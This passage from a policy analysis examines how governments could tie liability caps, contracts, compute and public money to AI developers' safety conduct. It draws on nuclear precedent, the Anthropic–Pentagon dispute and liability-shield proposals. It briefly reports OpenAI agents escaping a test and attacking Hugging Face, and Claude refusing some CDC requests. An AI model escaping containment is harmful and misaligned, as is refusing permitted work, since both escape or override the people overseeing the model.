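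Above the cap, Congress has committed to decide whether victims need more help, but the law specifies no amount or source of money. This resembles constructive ambiguity, except that the victims face the uncertainty, while owners know exactly where their liability ends. The uncovered damage could be large. The 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, has caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public, and the Congressional Research Service calculates that the American liability limit for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion.

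Reactors below 100 megawatts are not part of the pool. Their owners buy between $4.5 million and $74 million of insurance, and the government pays for further damage up to the old limit of $560 million. A plant with six of NuScale's 77-megawatt reactors would need at most $74 million of insurance, so taxpayers could owe $486 million or more.

In 2024 Congress extended the Act to the end of 2065. Earlier extensions were shorter, and Congress used those of 1988 and 2005 to change the terms. Congress can still amend the Act at any time, but no deadline will force it to for four decades. Reactors that already have cover would keep it even if the Act lapsed.

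### How protection depends on conduct

The Price-Anderson Act ties liability protection to safety oversight mainly through the licence. An owner can't run a commercial reactor without one, inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) work at the plants full time, and the NRC can impose fines or order a shutdown. But a licensed reactor keeps its liability cover for as long as it operates, so a badly run plant has the same liability cap as a well-run one.

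Owners must also give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation, which the Act calls an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". Victims then don't have to prove carelessness, which helps them get paid but treats careful and careless owners alike. The NRC applies the term strictly. In 1980 it decided that the Three Mile Island accident, the worst at an American nuclear power plant, did not qualify.

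The industry's own inspections provide a third connection. Months after the Three Mile Island accident, the utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. INPO grades each plant from 1 (best) to 5 and, like bank examiners, keeps the grades confidential. The grades reportedly affect the premiums a plant pays to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the utilities' mutual insurer. This company insures the owner's own site, for which the NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of cover. A poor grade may therefore raise a plant's premiums, but it doesn't change what the owner would owe the Price-Anderson pool.

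Any discount on liability insurance is small compared with the income from running a plant. The insurance cost an average of $1.5 million per site in 2025. A 20% discount would save $300,000, which a 1,000-megawatt reactor selling power at $40 a megawatt-hour earns in about eight hours. Owners have much more to gain from avoiding an unplanned shutdown than from a discount.

The Act also covers contractors that run nuclear facilities for the Department of Energy (DOE). The government would pay all their liabilities to the public, up to $16.6 billion per accident. According to DOE's *Price-Anderson Act Report to Congress* (2023), this indemnity has been mandatory since 1988 in every DOE contract that involves a risk of a nuclear accident. DOE therefore can't withhold it from a contractor with a poor safety record, although it can refuse the contract.

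Congress instead created civil penalties in 1988 for indemnified contractors that break safety rules. It exempted seven named organisations until 2005, and fines on a non-profit contractor still can't exceed its fees for the year. Employees and directors who knowingly and wilfully break the rules can be prosecuted. DOE says the indemnity supports safe practice, but it isn't a neutral judge because it also considers the indemnity essential to its own work.

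### The subsidy and the pool

Critics call the cap a subsidy because owners don't pay for damage above it. Estimates of the subsidy's value differ by a factor of more than thirty. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at about $22 million per reactor per year in 1990. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes reworked their calculation in 1998 and got about $2.3 million, while the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000 in 2008.

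The subsidy is hard to estimate, largely because there is a lack of data on very large accidents. If such an accident caused $100 billion of damage, the damage would exceed the cap by $83.7 billion. With a one-in-a-million chance per reactor per year, the subsidy would be worth about $84,000 per reactor per year. With a chance of one in 10,000, it would be worth about $8.4 million. Insurers' prices can't be used to determine the likelihood of such an accident, because insurers cover only the first $500 million.

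The result also depends on what the owner would have paid without the Act. Suppose a utility worth $5 billion owns one reactor, which causes $20 billion of damage. Without the Act, the utility would lose everything, and victims would get its $5 billion plus any insurance. Under the Act, victims can collect $16.3 billion, but the utility owes the pool no more than $165.9 million. The Act therefore protects victims when a firm can't pay, but it also removes much of the firm's reason to fear their claims.

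The other owners would pay most of the bill, which supporters see as an advantage. A precaution that lowered the yearly chance of the $5 billion accident above by one in 1,000 would save the pool an average of $4.5 million a year. The owner of a single reactor would get only about $47,000 of that. If the precaution cost $1 million, the pool would gain from insisting on it, but each of the other owners would also save only about $47,000 per reactor. None of them has much reason to police a careless operator alone, so they need a body such as INPO to do it.

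The best-known case of such policing is Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, which the NRC shut in March 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years with little result. In early 1988 its president told the utility's board that management was to blame, and the two top executives soon left. Joseph Rees argues in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that INPO's influence depended on the NRC's power to step in. Peach Bottom is therefore reasonable evidence that operators can discipline one another with a strong regulator behind them, but not that they would do so without one.

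### The safety record

By the industry's count, unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. The Congressional Research Service reports that no accident since 1957 has caused more damage to the public than the first layer of insurance could cover.

The pool's effect is hard to separate from the effects of other changes. It had existed for only a few years when the Three Mile Island accident led to INPO, new NRC rules and better operator training. Every large reactor had to join the pool, so there are no similar American reactors outside it to compare. Owners also had more to gain from reliable plants once many states opened their electricity markets to competition. Catherine Hausman's 2014 study of plants that changed hands under those reforms found no decline in safety, which suggests that the profit from keeping a reactor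 running can itself encourage care.

### Three Mile Island and Davis-Besse

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979 cost the insurers about $71 million in claims and litigation. The owners' own losses, which the Act does not cap, were much larger. They lost a reactor that had been in commercial service for three months, and cleaning it up cost about $1 billion. The NRC also kept the undamaged reactor next to it shut until October 1985. Nuclear plant owners could see that an accident would be ruinously expensive even if the public's claims were small.

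Davis-Besse, in Ohio, is a better test of enforcement because the problem was detectable before any accident. In autumn 2001 NRC staff suspected cracks in the reactor's lid and drafted an order to shut the reactor down by 31 December. Its owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for the next refuelling, and the NRC let it run until 16 February. Workers then discovered that leaking acid had corroded a hole through the lid's thick steel, leaving only a lining about a centimetre thick to hold back the pressure.

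The NRC's inspector general concluded that the delay was largely meant to spare FirstEnergy expense. The Government Accountability Office later found that NRC inspections had given an inaccurate and incomplete picture of the plant's condition. As with Silicon Valley Bank, examiners had extensive access but missed a serious weakness, and regulators hesitated to act when they began to suspect one.

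The plant stayed shut for two years, which cost FirstEnergy roughly $600 million in repairs and replacement power. The NRC fined the company $5.45 million, and the company paid another $28 million to avoid prosecution. Davis-Besse kept its licence, which the NRC extended in 2015. A long shutdown was therefore a serious threat, but the NRC used it only after forbearance had allowed the plant to run for weeks in a dangerous state.

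The NRC did not cancel the indemnity after either episode. The insurance and the pool exist to pay victims, so taking them away from a careless owner would also leave its neighbours unprotected. Shutdowns and fines avoid this problem because they hurt only the company and its customers.

### Protection through the Department of Energy

DOE can authorise some reactors without an NRC licence. Orrick's *Beyond the NRC* (2026) explains that the law limits this power to DOE's own programmes and research, and excludes reactors that mainly supply the grid or demonstrate that a design is ready for commercial use. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14301* (May 2025) declared that testing advanced reactors would count as research for the foreseeable future if DOE had enough control over them and they sold no commercial power. It told DOE to approve at least three reactors outside the national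 laboratories, with the goal that they sustain a chain reaction by 4 July 2026.

The Department of Energy (DOE) rewrote its procedure to meet the deadline. Its *5 Fast Facts about DOE Reactor Authorization* (2026) reports that the department cut the procedure from 17 steps to 11 and removed more than 900 of some 1,500 pages of guidance. Three reactors met the deadline, according to the Breakthrough Journal's *From Paper to Real-Life Reactors*, though only one, built by Valar Atomics in Utah, was outside a national laboratory.

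DOE says its safety requirements are fundamentally similar to the NRC's. Nick Touran, a nuclear consultant quoted by Michigan Public (2025), says the worst possible accident is less severe at a smaller reactor. The *Breakthrough Journal* argues that building prototypes exposes faults while they are still cheap to fix. These are good reasons to have a separate route for small test reactors. But DOE both promotes these reactors and judges their safety, a combination Congress ended in 1974. It also had to meet a presidential deadline after losing staff to budget cuts.

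The executive order does not mention indemnity. Since the 1988 rule applies to every DOE contract with a nuclear risk, the pilot reactors are probably covered, and taxpayers would then pay for an accident with no contribution from the pool. However, Orrick notes that companies building reactors for the Army's Project Janus will not automatically be covered under either the NRC's system or DOE's, so they will have to negotiate for cover.

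The reactor company Oklo shows why a second route matters. In January 2022 the NRC rejected its application for a reactor in Idaho because the company had not supplied enough safety information. Oklo has since changed the design, and the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026) lists its planned 75-megawatt Idaho reactor under DOE authorisation. The new design may well be safe, but an NRC rejection deters a company less if another agency can approve its next attempt.

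The two routes are also converging. On 22 October 2026 the NRC finalised a rule that lets commercial applicants use analyses and test data from DOE and military demonstrations (Patel, 2026, *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data*). A draft of the U.S. Senate's *Nuclear Energy Innovation and Deployment Act of 2026* (2026) would go much further. It would let DOE authorise commercial reactors on federal land or for federal purposes, including selling electricity to federal power agencies, and apply DOE's Price-Anderson protection to them.

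Courts can also extend protection to firms that never qualified for it directly. In February 2025 a federal appeals court broadened DOE's indemnity in a case brought by the Cotter Corporation, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2025). The Department of Justice (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to review the ruling, arguing that Cotter was never a government contractor and had only bought nuclear material that someone else produced under a government contract.

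In the worked example, owners who make the safety effort to qualify for 60 percent cover have an expected cost of 6. If a second route offers the same cover without the effort, their expected cost is 4, from a 10 percent chance of losing the uncovered 40. They will choose that route even if the state always refuses support to firms that fail the first test. To keep them careful, the second route would have to cost more than 2 or cover less than 40 percent of the loss.

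If Congress tied legal protection for AI developers to a civilian safety licence, a developer that failed to qualify might still be able to seek indemnity under a defence contract. Public Law 85-804, which Orrick suggests the Army could use for Project Janus, lets the government indemnify contractors for unusually hazardous work, and it is not limited to nuclear power.

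## Making compute, contracts and public money depend on safety conduct

Much of what a government can give an AI developer, such as land for data centres, computing time and contracts, is useful in ordinary years, whereas a nuclear operator benefits from its liability cap only after an accident. A threat to take these benefits away is more believable than a threat to refuse a rescue. In the earlier example, each refusal of a rescue cost the public 30 more than helping would have. If the state cancels a contract, it only has to replace what it was buying, and it can cancel before the developer needs a rescue.

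Some support helps a developer both before and after it gets into trouble. A loan guarantee pays out only if the borrower defaults, but it lowers the borrower's interest bill every year. A bailout can also look like an ordinary benefit. Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* uses legal scholar Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, such as share purchases and loan guarantees, and covert ones, such as relief from taxes or legal duties. A useful test for a bailout is whether the state would have given the same benefit, on the same terms, to a developer that was not in trouble.

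### What a contract has to be worth

In the first worked example, owners who are certain that the state will cover 60 percent of their loss save only 2 by making a safety effort that costs 4. Suppose the rescue remains certain, but the owners also have a government contract worth 10 in profit, which the state cancels if inspectors find that the developer has skipped the effort. If inspectors would catch a careless developer 20 percent of the time, skipping the effort costs the owners another 2 on average. The effort then saves them 4, equal to its cost, so any higher chance of detection makes it worthwhile.

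Write *C* for the value of the contract, and *d* for the chance that a careless developer loses it minus the chance that a careful one does. With *q* as the rescue probability and *s* as the cover, the owners make the effort if:

*d* × *C* > 4 − 5 × (1 − *q* × *s*)

If rescue were certain and covered the owners' whole loss, the right-hand side would be 4, and *d* would have to exceed 40 percent. Mistakes reduce *d*. If the state wrongly cancelled the contracts of 15 percent of careful developers, it would have to catch more than 35 percent of careless ones to keep owners careful at 60 percent cover. If careful developers were more likely than careless ones to lose their contracts, the contract would discourage care.

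The threat of cancellation is weakest against a developer already in trouble. Owners who expect their company to fail within months have little reason to care about next year's contract, and the state has more to lose by cancelling it. If cancellation raised a weak developer's chance of failure from 10 to 30 percent, the expected cost of rescues would rise by 4.

### Federal land and public computers

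On 14 January 2025, in his last week in office, President Biden signed an executive order that linked federal land to the testing of AI models. *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025) directed the Defense and Energy departments each to look for at least three sites for data centres that could train frontier models. Developers would lease the land at market value and pay all other costs, so the state was offering suitable land and help with permits, but no money.

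The leases were to include security standards that protected, among other things, model weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. Developers would also have to sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, to help it evaluate models for national security and other serious risks, and take part in recurring assessments of their models' implications for national security. The White House listed AI safety among the order's aims.

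These terms were rather weak. The agreement was meant to "facilitate" evaluations, and the lease term requiring it did not require models to achieve any particular result. That term covered only models that a developer built, ran, stored or worked on at the site, so the developer could have avoided it by training its riskiest model elsewhere. The secretaries of Defense and Energy could also leave out a term if they thought it conflicted with national defence or the public interest.

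President Trump revoked Biden's order on 23 July 2025, five months before construction was supposed to start, in one sentence of *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). The White House justified the revocation in *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) by saying that Biden's order would have burdened data centres with "pages of DEI and climate requirements". Biden's order did contain long provisions on clean energy and labour standards, but the revocation also removed its testing and security duties.

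Trump's order offers developers more support while requiring less of them. A data centre qualifies if, for example, its sponsor has committed at least $500 million or it needs more than 100 megawatts of new power. Support could include loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and promises to buy a project's output. The order also makes federal land available. It mentions national security and the protection of military sites but contains no terms on testing AI models. Agencies could still write such terms into individual leases.

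The order came more than three months before Sarah Friar spoke of a federal guarantee for OpenAI's data centres, so loan guarantees for such projects were already an option. The Open Markets Institute also points out that, weeks after Friar's remark, David Sacks wrote that a reversal in AI investment "would risk recession" and that "we can't afford to go backwards". A lender could reasonably have given this statement as much weight as his earlier promise of no bailout.

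The government has the most power over a site before it signs the lease. Biden's order allowed developers to own the data centres they built on federal land. If the government had ended a lease after a developer had spent billions on a data centre, it would have faced a lawsuit and would not have owned the building.

European governments own some of the computers, so they can cut off a user more easily, but their programmes mainly serve researchers and smaller companies. Britain's AI Research Resource includes Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that draws about 5 megawatts, one twentieth of the power threshold in Trump's order. The European Union's AI Factories give start-ups and small firms time on public supercomputers. The EU promotes the factories as a way to build trustworthy AI, but the safety duties in its AI Act apply to the most capable models whether or not their developers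 use a public machine. A frontier developer would lose almost nothing if either programme excluded it. The planned "gigafactories", with around 100,000 advanced chips each, could give the EU more influence if leading developers wanted to use them.

### What American agencies ask of AI suppliers

American agencies already check AI suppliers quite thoroughly for security. Anthropic, for example, went through 18 months of vetting before the Defense Department cleared it for top-secret work. It also received the highest levels of cloud security certification for unclassified data. The department and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it for operations.

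Other rules concern what a model will say or do. An executive order of July 2025 requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. If an agency ends a contract because the supplier broke these terms and did not fix the breach, the supplier pays to remove the model. A safety condition could copy this clause to make ending a contract cheaper for the state. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all his department's contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use".

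None of these rules makes a contract depend on how well a developer guards against a catastrophic accident. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* mentions a Senate bill that would come closer, since it deals with incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers.

### The dispute over Anthropic's usage limits

The "any lawful use" rule led to the first major test of the American government's buying power over a frontier developer. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms allowed the department to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but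 prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. When the department asked Anthropic that autumn to permit all lawful uses, the company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, allowing six months for departments that relied on them. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence.

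The department argues that the military, acting within the law, should decide how to use what it buys, and that a supplier's restrictions amount to a veto. It also fears that a restricted model could fail during an operation. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company had wanted the department to call in real time for permission to exceed one of the limits.

Anthropic says that Claude is not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. It accepts that the government makes military decisions, and offered to help the department switch to another supplier. Once the department has installed a model, Anthropic can't change it, turn it off or see how the department uses it.

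Two courts have ruled on the designation, each under a different law. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco decided most of the case in Anthropic's favor. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

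On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The majority thought the department had reason to fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary and authorised by contract. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as saying that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

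The two courts also described Anthropic's restrictions differently. Lin treated the usage limits as contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. The appeals court relied on Anthropic's own statement that it builds restrictions into Claude. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a developer that can't control an installed model can still train it to refuse certain requests before delivery. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, although Anthropic helped solve the problem and nothing suggested malice. The department's worry has some basis, but Lin noted that the department's records did not explain why its own tests would fail to detect such behaviour.

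For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own work and its contractors' work for it, but other agencies may use the model. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) considers a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

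### What the dispute implies for safety conditions

A government's buying power can weaken a developer's safeguards as well as strengthen them. If Anthropic is right that its two limits prevent dangerous uses, the department penalised it for being careful, which makes *d* negative for that kind of care. If the department is right, the limits endangered soldiers. But a government could insist on unrestricted use and still require its suppliers to test their models thoroughly and protect them from theft.

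The agreement itself gave the department little power over Anthropic. In the worked example, the threat has to cost careless owners 2 on average, or 2 percent of the 100 they would lose if the developer failed. The Open Markets Institute put Anthropic's value at $380 billion in early 2026, so 2 percent would be $7.6 billion. Even if Anthropic were certain to lose the whole $200 million, and all of it were profit, the loss would be 38 times too small. The designation was a much greater threat because it also affected other customers, and Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business.

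This makes it hard to design a penalty that is both lawful and large enough. Lin accepted that the department could choose another supplier, but objected to the retaliation, the missing procedure and the much wider ban. A government could enforce a safety condition without these problems by writing it into contracts in advance, giving the developer a chance to respond and cancelling only the contract. But that penalty might be too small to change a large developer's behaviour. The appeals court's ruling leaves the department a stronger penalty. Anthropic argues that, on the majority's reading, the law "presumptively reaches every government contractor". If so, a later defence secretary might try to use it against a developer whose models were unsafe.

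The government also found it hard to do without Claude. It needed a six-month transition and threatened Anthropic with legal consequences if the company did not help during that time. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally made the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that he thought the two sides were "very close" to a deal. By April officials were discussing how to work with the company on Mythos, its new model, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency was already deploying it.

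Anthropic still had not dropped its two limits when the courts ruled. Hegseth had told it that the department had other suppliers who raised no such concerns, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Competition between developers would also make safety conditions easier to enforce, as long as at least one capable supplier met them. If none did, the state would have to relax them or do without a frontier model.

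### Shares in the developer

A state that funds a company can ask for a share of it in return. The Trump administration has announced 49 corporate investments worth $30.8 billion, according to a Council on Foreign Relations count cited in *Trump says he talked Nvidia’s board into reinstating Jensen Huang* (Osmonbekov, 2026). In August 2025 it agreed to buy almost 10 percent of the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion, which made the government Intel's largest shareholder.

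The government had already committed money to Intel under the CHIPS Act of 2022, which supports American chip production. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, argued that taxpayers should get shares in exchange. Intel announced that the government would be a passive owner, with no board seat or special access to information, and would vote with the board on most matters. The deal also cancelled the clawback terms on earlier grants, so the government lost some of its power over how the company behaved. SAN reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren criticised the administration for failing to secure worker protections guaranteed under the CHIPS Act.

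The proposed OpenAI stake would give the state even less to bargain with. Sam Altman first suggested the idea in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*, and the talks had produced no terms by June 2026. OpenAI would give 5 percent of its shares to a public fund that would pay citizens. Since the state would not pay for the shares, it would have no money to withhold if OpenAI later neglected safety. A 5 percent shareholder would also struggle to change the company's decisions. The Decoder suggests the stake could protect OpenAI from future regulation.

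A rival bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would impose a one-time 50 percent tax, paid in shares, on the largest AI companies and give the government votes and board seats. Half the votes would normally be enough to block decisions that need shareholders' approval. Government directors could also see internal test results and incident reports that an outside regulator might struggle to obtain. The bill had not had a committee hearing by July.

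Public ownership could lead a company to spend more on safety than private shareholders would choose. In the first example, safety effort was worth 50 to society but only 5 to the owners. A government that controlled the company and cared about harm to outsiders would pay up to 50 for it.

But a larger stake also makes it more expensive for the state to put safety first. Suppose delaying a model for further testing would cut OpenAI's $852 billion value by 10 percent. A government with 5 percent of the shares would lose about $4.3 billion, while one with half would lose about $43 billion. Citizens who received payments from a public fund would share the loss, and they might blame the officials who ordered the delay.

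A recent case involving Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, shows how a share price can affect enforcement. In November 2026 Trump helped persuade Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive. Osmonbekov reports that, by Trump's account, he assured the board that his administration would not punish Nvidia for possible breaches of export controls or securities law if it took Huang back. Trump said the falling share price had helped him persuade the board. Huang's importance to the industry, the government's cut of Nvidia's sales to China and Trump's own Nvidia shares may also have played a part. The case did not concern AI safety, but it is a clear example of a president offering forbearance to a company he considered important.

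A state can hold votes in a company without a share of its profits. A golden share like the one in U.S. Steel would give the state some control over an AI developer's risky decisions, and the state would not lose money when it used that control.

### Which levers could a state use?

The table compares the main forms of support. Its entries on dependence and cost are judgments, because no government has yet withdrawn most of these benefits from a frontier developer over its safety record.

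| Lever | Who controls it | How much the developer depends on it | How fast the state can withdraw it | What withdrawal costs the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal sites | Defense, Energy and Interior departments | Moderately, if private sites with enough power are scarce | Quickly before signing, very slowly after construction | Little before signing, then a legal dispute and lost computing capacity |
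| Public computers in Britain and the EU | Public research and computing bodies | Hardly at all at the frontier | At the next allocation, or sooner | Almost nothing |
| Defence contracts | Defense secretary, subject to the courts | Little for one contract, more if contractors must follow | At once on paper, about six months in practice | A replacement model and possibly weaker capabilities |
| Loans and guarantees | Commerce Department and other lending agencies | Heavily, if the developer relies on debt | Before signing, or between instalments | Possibly the failure that the state wanted to avoid |
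| Shares | The president, with Congress for a new public fund | Little once the state has paid | Over months, through a sale | A lower price for its own shares |

Developers tend to depend least on the benefits that a state can withdraw most easily. For example, public computing time is easy to cut off, but frontier developers hardly need it. A loan guarantee may be essential to a developer with large debts, so the state would be reluctant to end it.

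The state can reduce this problem by leaving existing support in place and refusing only the next site, contract or guarantee. The refusal still hurts a developer that plans to keep growing, because each generation of models has so far needed more computing power than the last. It would have less effect on a developer that had already built enough capacity or could raise all the money it needed privately.

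The officials in charge may also be reluctant to enforce the conditions. Under Biden's order, the AI Safety Institute would have helped to evaluate the models, but the secretaries of Defense and Energy would have controlled the leases. The secretaries were also responsible for getting the data centres built, with a target of full operation by the end of 2027.

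## Legal protection and public insurance in exchange for certified safety

A government can also help an AI developer by limiting the damages that people harmed by its systems can claim. Such a law costs the treasury nothing when it passes, because people harmed in a later accident bear the losses they cannot recover. The Price-Anderson Act shields reactor owners from claims above a cap, though they must first pay into a pool for victims.

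In the first worked example, the owners lose 100 if the developer fails. Suppose 60 of this is compensation to victims and 40 is lost business. A law that blocks the victims' claims reduces the owners' loss to 40, just as a bailout covering 60 percent would, and the owners again skip the safety effort. Victims, rather than taxpayers, then bear the loss of 60.

Company law already gives shareholders some legal protection by limiting their losses to what they invested. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, calls limited liability a privilege that assumes victims will be compensated some other way, which is impossible after a large enough catastrophe. The proposals below would add to that privilege, and some would require safety in return.

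### Dean Ball's proposal

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Dean Ball, 2025) sets out the most detailed version. Ball, a policy researcher with no connection to the Lehman study, was then a fellow at Fathom, an organisation that later hoped to certify developers itself.

1. A legislature creates a commission that licenses private certifiers, which must have technical expertise and be independent of the industry.
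2. Each certifier publishes its own standards for safety and security.
3. A developer can apply to a certifier or stay outside the scheme, under ordinary law.
4. The certifier audits its developers once a year.
5. Nobody can bring a tort claim (a civil claim for injury or damage) against a certified developer over harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
6. The developer loses this protection if the certifier finds that it has broken the standards. The protection also doesn't apply if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
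7. The commission periodically reviews the certifiers and can revoke the licence of a negligent one, in which case all of that certifier's clients lose their protection.

In effect, certified developers would no longer have to pay for ordinary carelessness that makes misuse easier. They would still be liable for harm their models cause when nobody is misusing them. Ball's example of such harm is a model that escapes from a test and starts defrauding people, so the protection would probably not have covered the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face.

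Ball argues that AI is a basic technology like electricity or the telephone, and that fraud victims can't sue the phone company. He also thinks judges and juries without expertise would write the first safety standards, and that a single bad ruling could set American developers back by months in competing with China. But a developer's care matters much more than a phone company's, because a phone company can do little about what callers say. Ball's own list of safeguards includes monitoring for illicit requests and making models harder to trick, and he says only the developer can take primary responsibility for them.

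He also points out that only about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85 percent under the federal programme for vaccine injuries. This is a good argument for a compensation fund, which his outline doesn't include.

### What happened to California's SB 813

California came close to testing the idea with SB 813, a bill by state senator Jerry McNerney that Fathom sponsored. The March 2025 version went further than Ball's proposal. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), certification would have been a defence against any claim for injury or property damage, whether or not anyone had misused the model. The defence would have excluded only intentional misconduct, so it would have protected even reckless developers. It would also have covered companies that used a certified model. In the committee's example,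 a company notices serious safety problems in its certified self-driving cars but puts them on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The family would have had no claim against the company or the developer.

McNerney agreed to weaken the protection. The next version, described in the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), required courts to presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, unless victims overturned that presumption with evidence. Under a later version, according to an analysis by the California Assembly, a state commission would set a minimum standard and an advanced one.

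The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 gives developers neither immunity nor a presumption in their favour (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Audits are voluntary, and a state agency designates the auditors. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case.

Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* says the exact meaning of that phrase is unclear but that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. The clause probably adds little. The state's trial lawyers opposed the 2025 bill, arguing that courts could already consider whether a company followed good standards. The clause also refers only to whether an audit was performed, so a developer could cite an audit it did badly in, though the victim's lawyers would no doubt ask to see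 the report. A developer that expects a poor report might prefer not to commission an audit.

### Protection offered in Washington

Senator Cynthia Lummis's Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, introduced in June 2025, offers narrower protection. It would shield developers from civil claims when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, makes a mistake while using an AI tool to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish and update technical documentation about the model and its limits. A developer would lose the protection if it engaged in reckless or wilful misconduct. Because the condition mainly concerns disclosure, a developer could qualify even if it had chosen not to fix a weakness, as long as it documented that weakness.

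In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to stop states from penalising developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. Mondaq's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* compares this to a liability shield but says the proposal's limits are unclear. By October the administration had shifted to embracing legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House preferred lawsuits to new rules, although experts warned that existing law might not cover AI agents that go rogue.

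A month later the president's AI task force recommended that federal agencies offer relief from liability for cyber incidents in their own enforcement. This would not stop victims from suing. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a think tank's newsletter, reports that the task force wanted at least 12 months of "regulatory flexibility" for companies that voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith.

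Accounts differ on who would benefit. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for companies whose defences were overwhelmed by an AI-driven attack. A Reuters report carried by Channel NewsAsia, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, also refers to victims of attacks, in this case critical infrastructure providers such as banks and energy companies. But a Bloomberg account in Shorouk News, *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, says that officials wanted to encourage AI companies to report serious incidents, and calls this a shift from the threats of October.

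Where these accounts include a condition, it is reporting. This has some value because a developer that fears punishment has a reason to hide early warning signs. But a company could meet the condition without taking any precautions. Robert Knake, a former White House cyber official quoted in Harvard Gazette's *Time for government, business leaders to figure out AI cybersecurity regulation* (2026), has suggested a better condition for software. Companies would be liable for a bad outcome unless they had taken basic steps, such as using the latest secure version of shared code.

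| Proposal | Who gets protection | Protection from | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean Ball, 2025 | certified developers | tort claims over misuse by others | yearly audits by a licensed certifier |
| SB 813, March 2025 | developers and users of certified models | injury and property claims, except for intentional misconduct | private certification |
| SB 813, May 2025 | certified developers | claims in which the victim has no evidence of carelessness | private certification |
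| SB 813, as signed | nobody for certain | nothing for certain, though courts can consider an audit | a voluntary audit |
| RISE Act, June 2025 | developers of tools that professionals use | civil claims over professionals' mistakes | published documentation |
| White House, March 2026 | developers | state penalties for other people's unlawful use | none that Mondaq reports |
| Task force, November 2026 | attacked companies, or AI companies on one account | enforcement by federal agencies | reporting in good faith |

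Protection from lawsuits would require an act of Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think it is too early to say what AI legislation the party will pursue.

### Does protection remove more care than certification adds?

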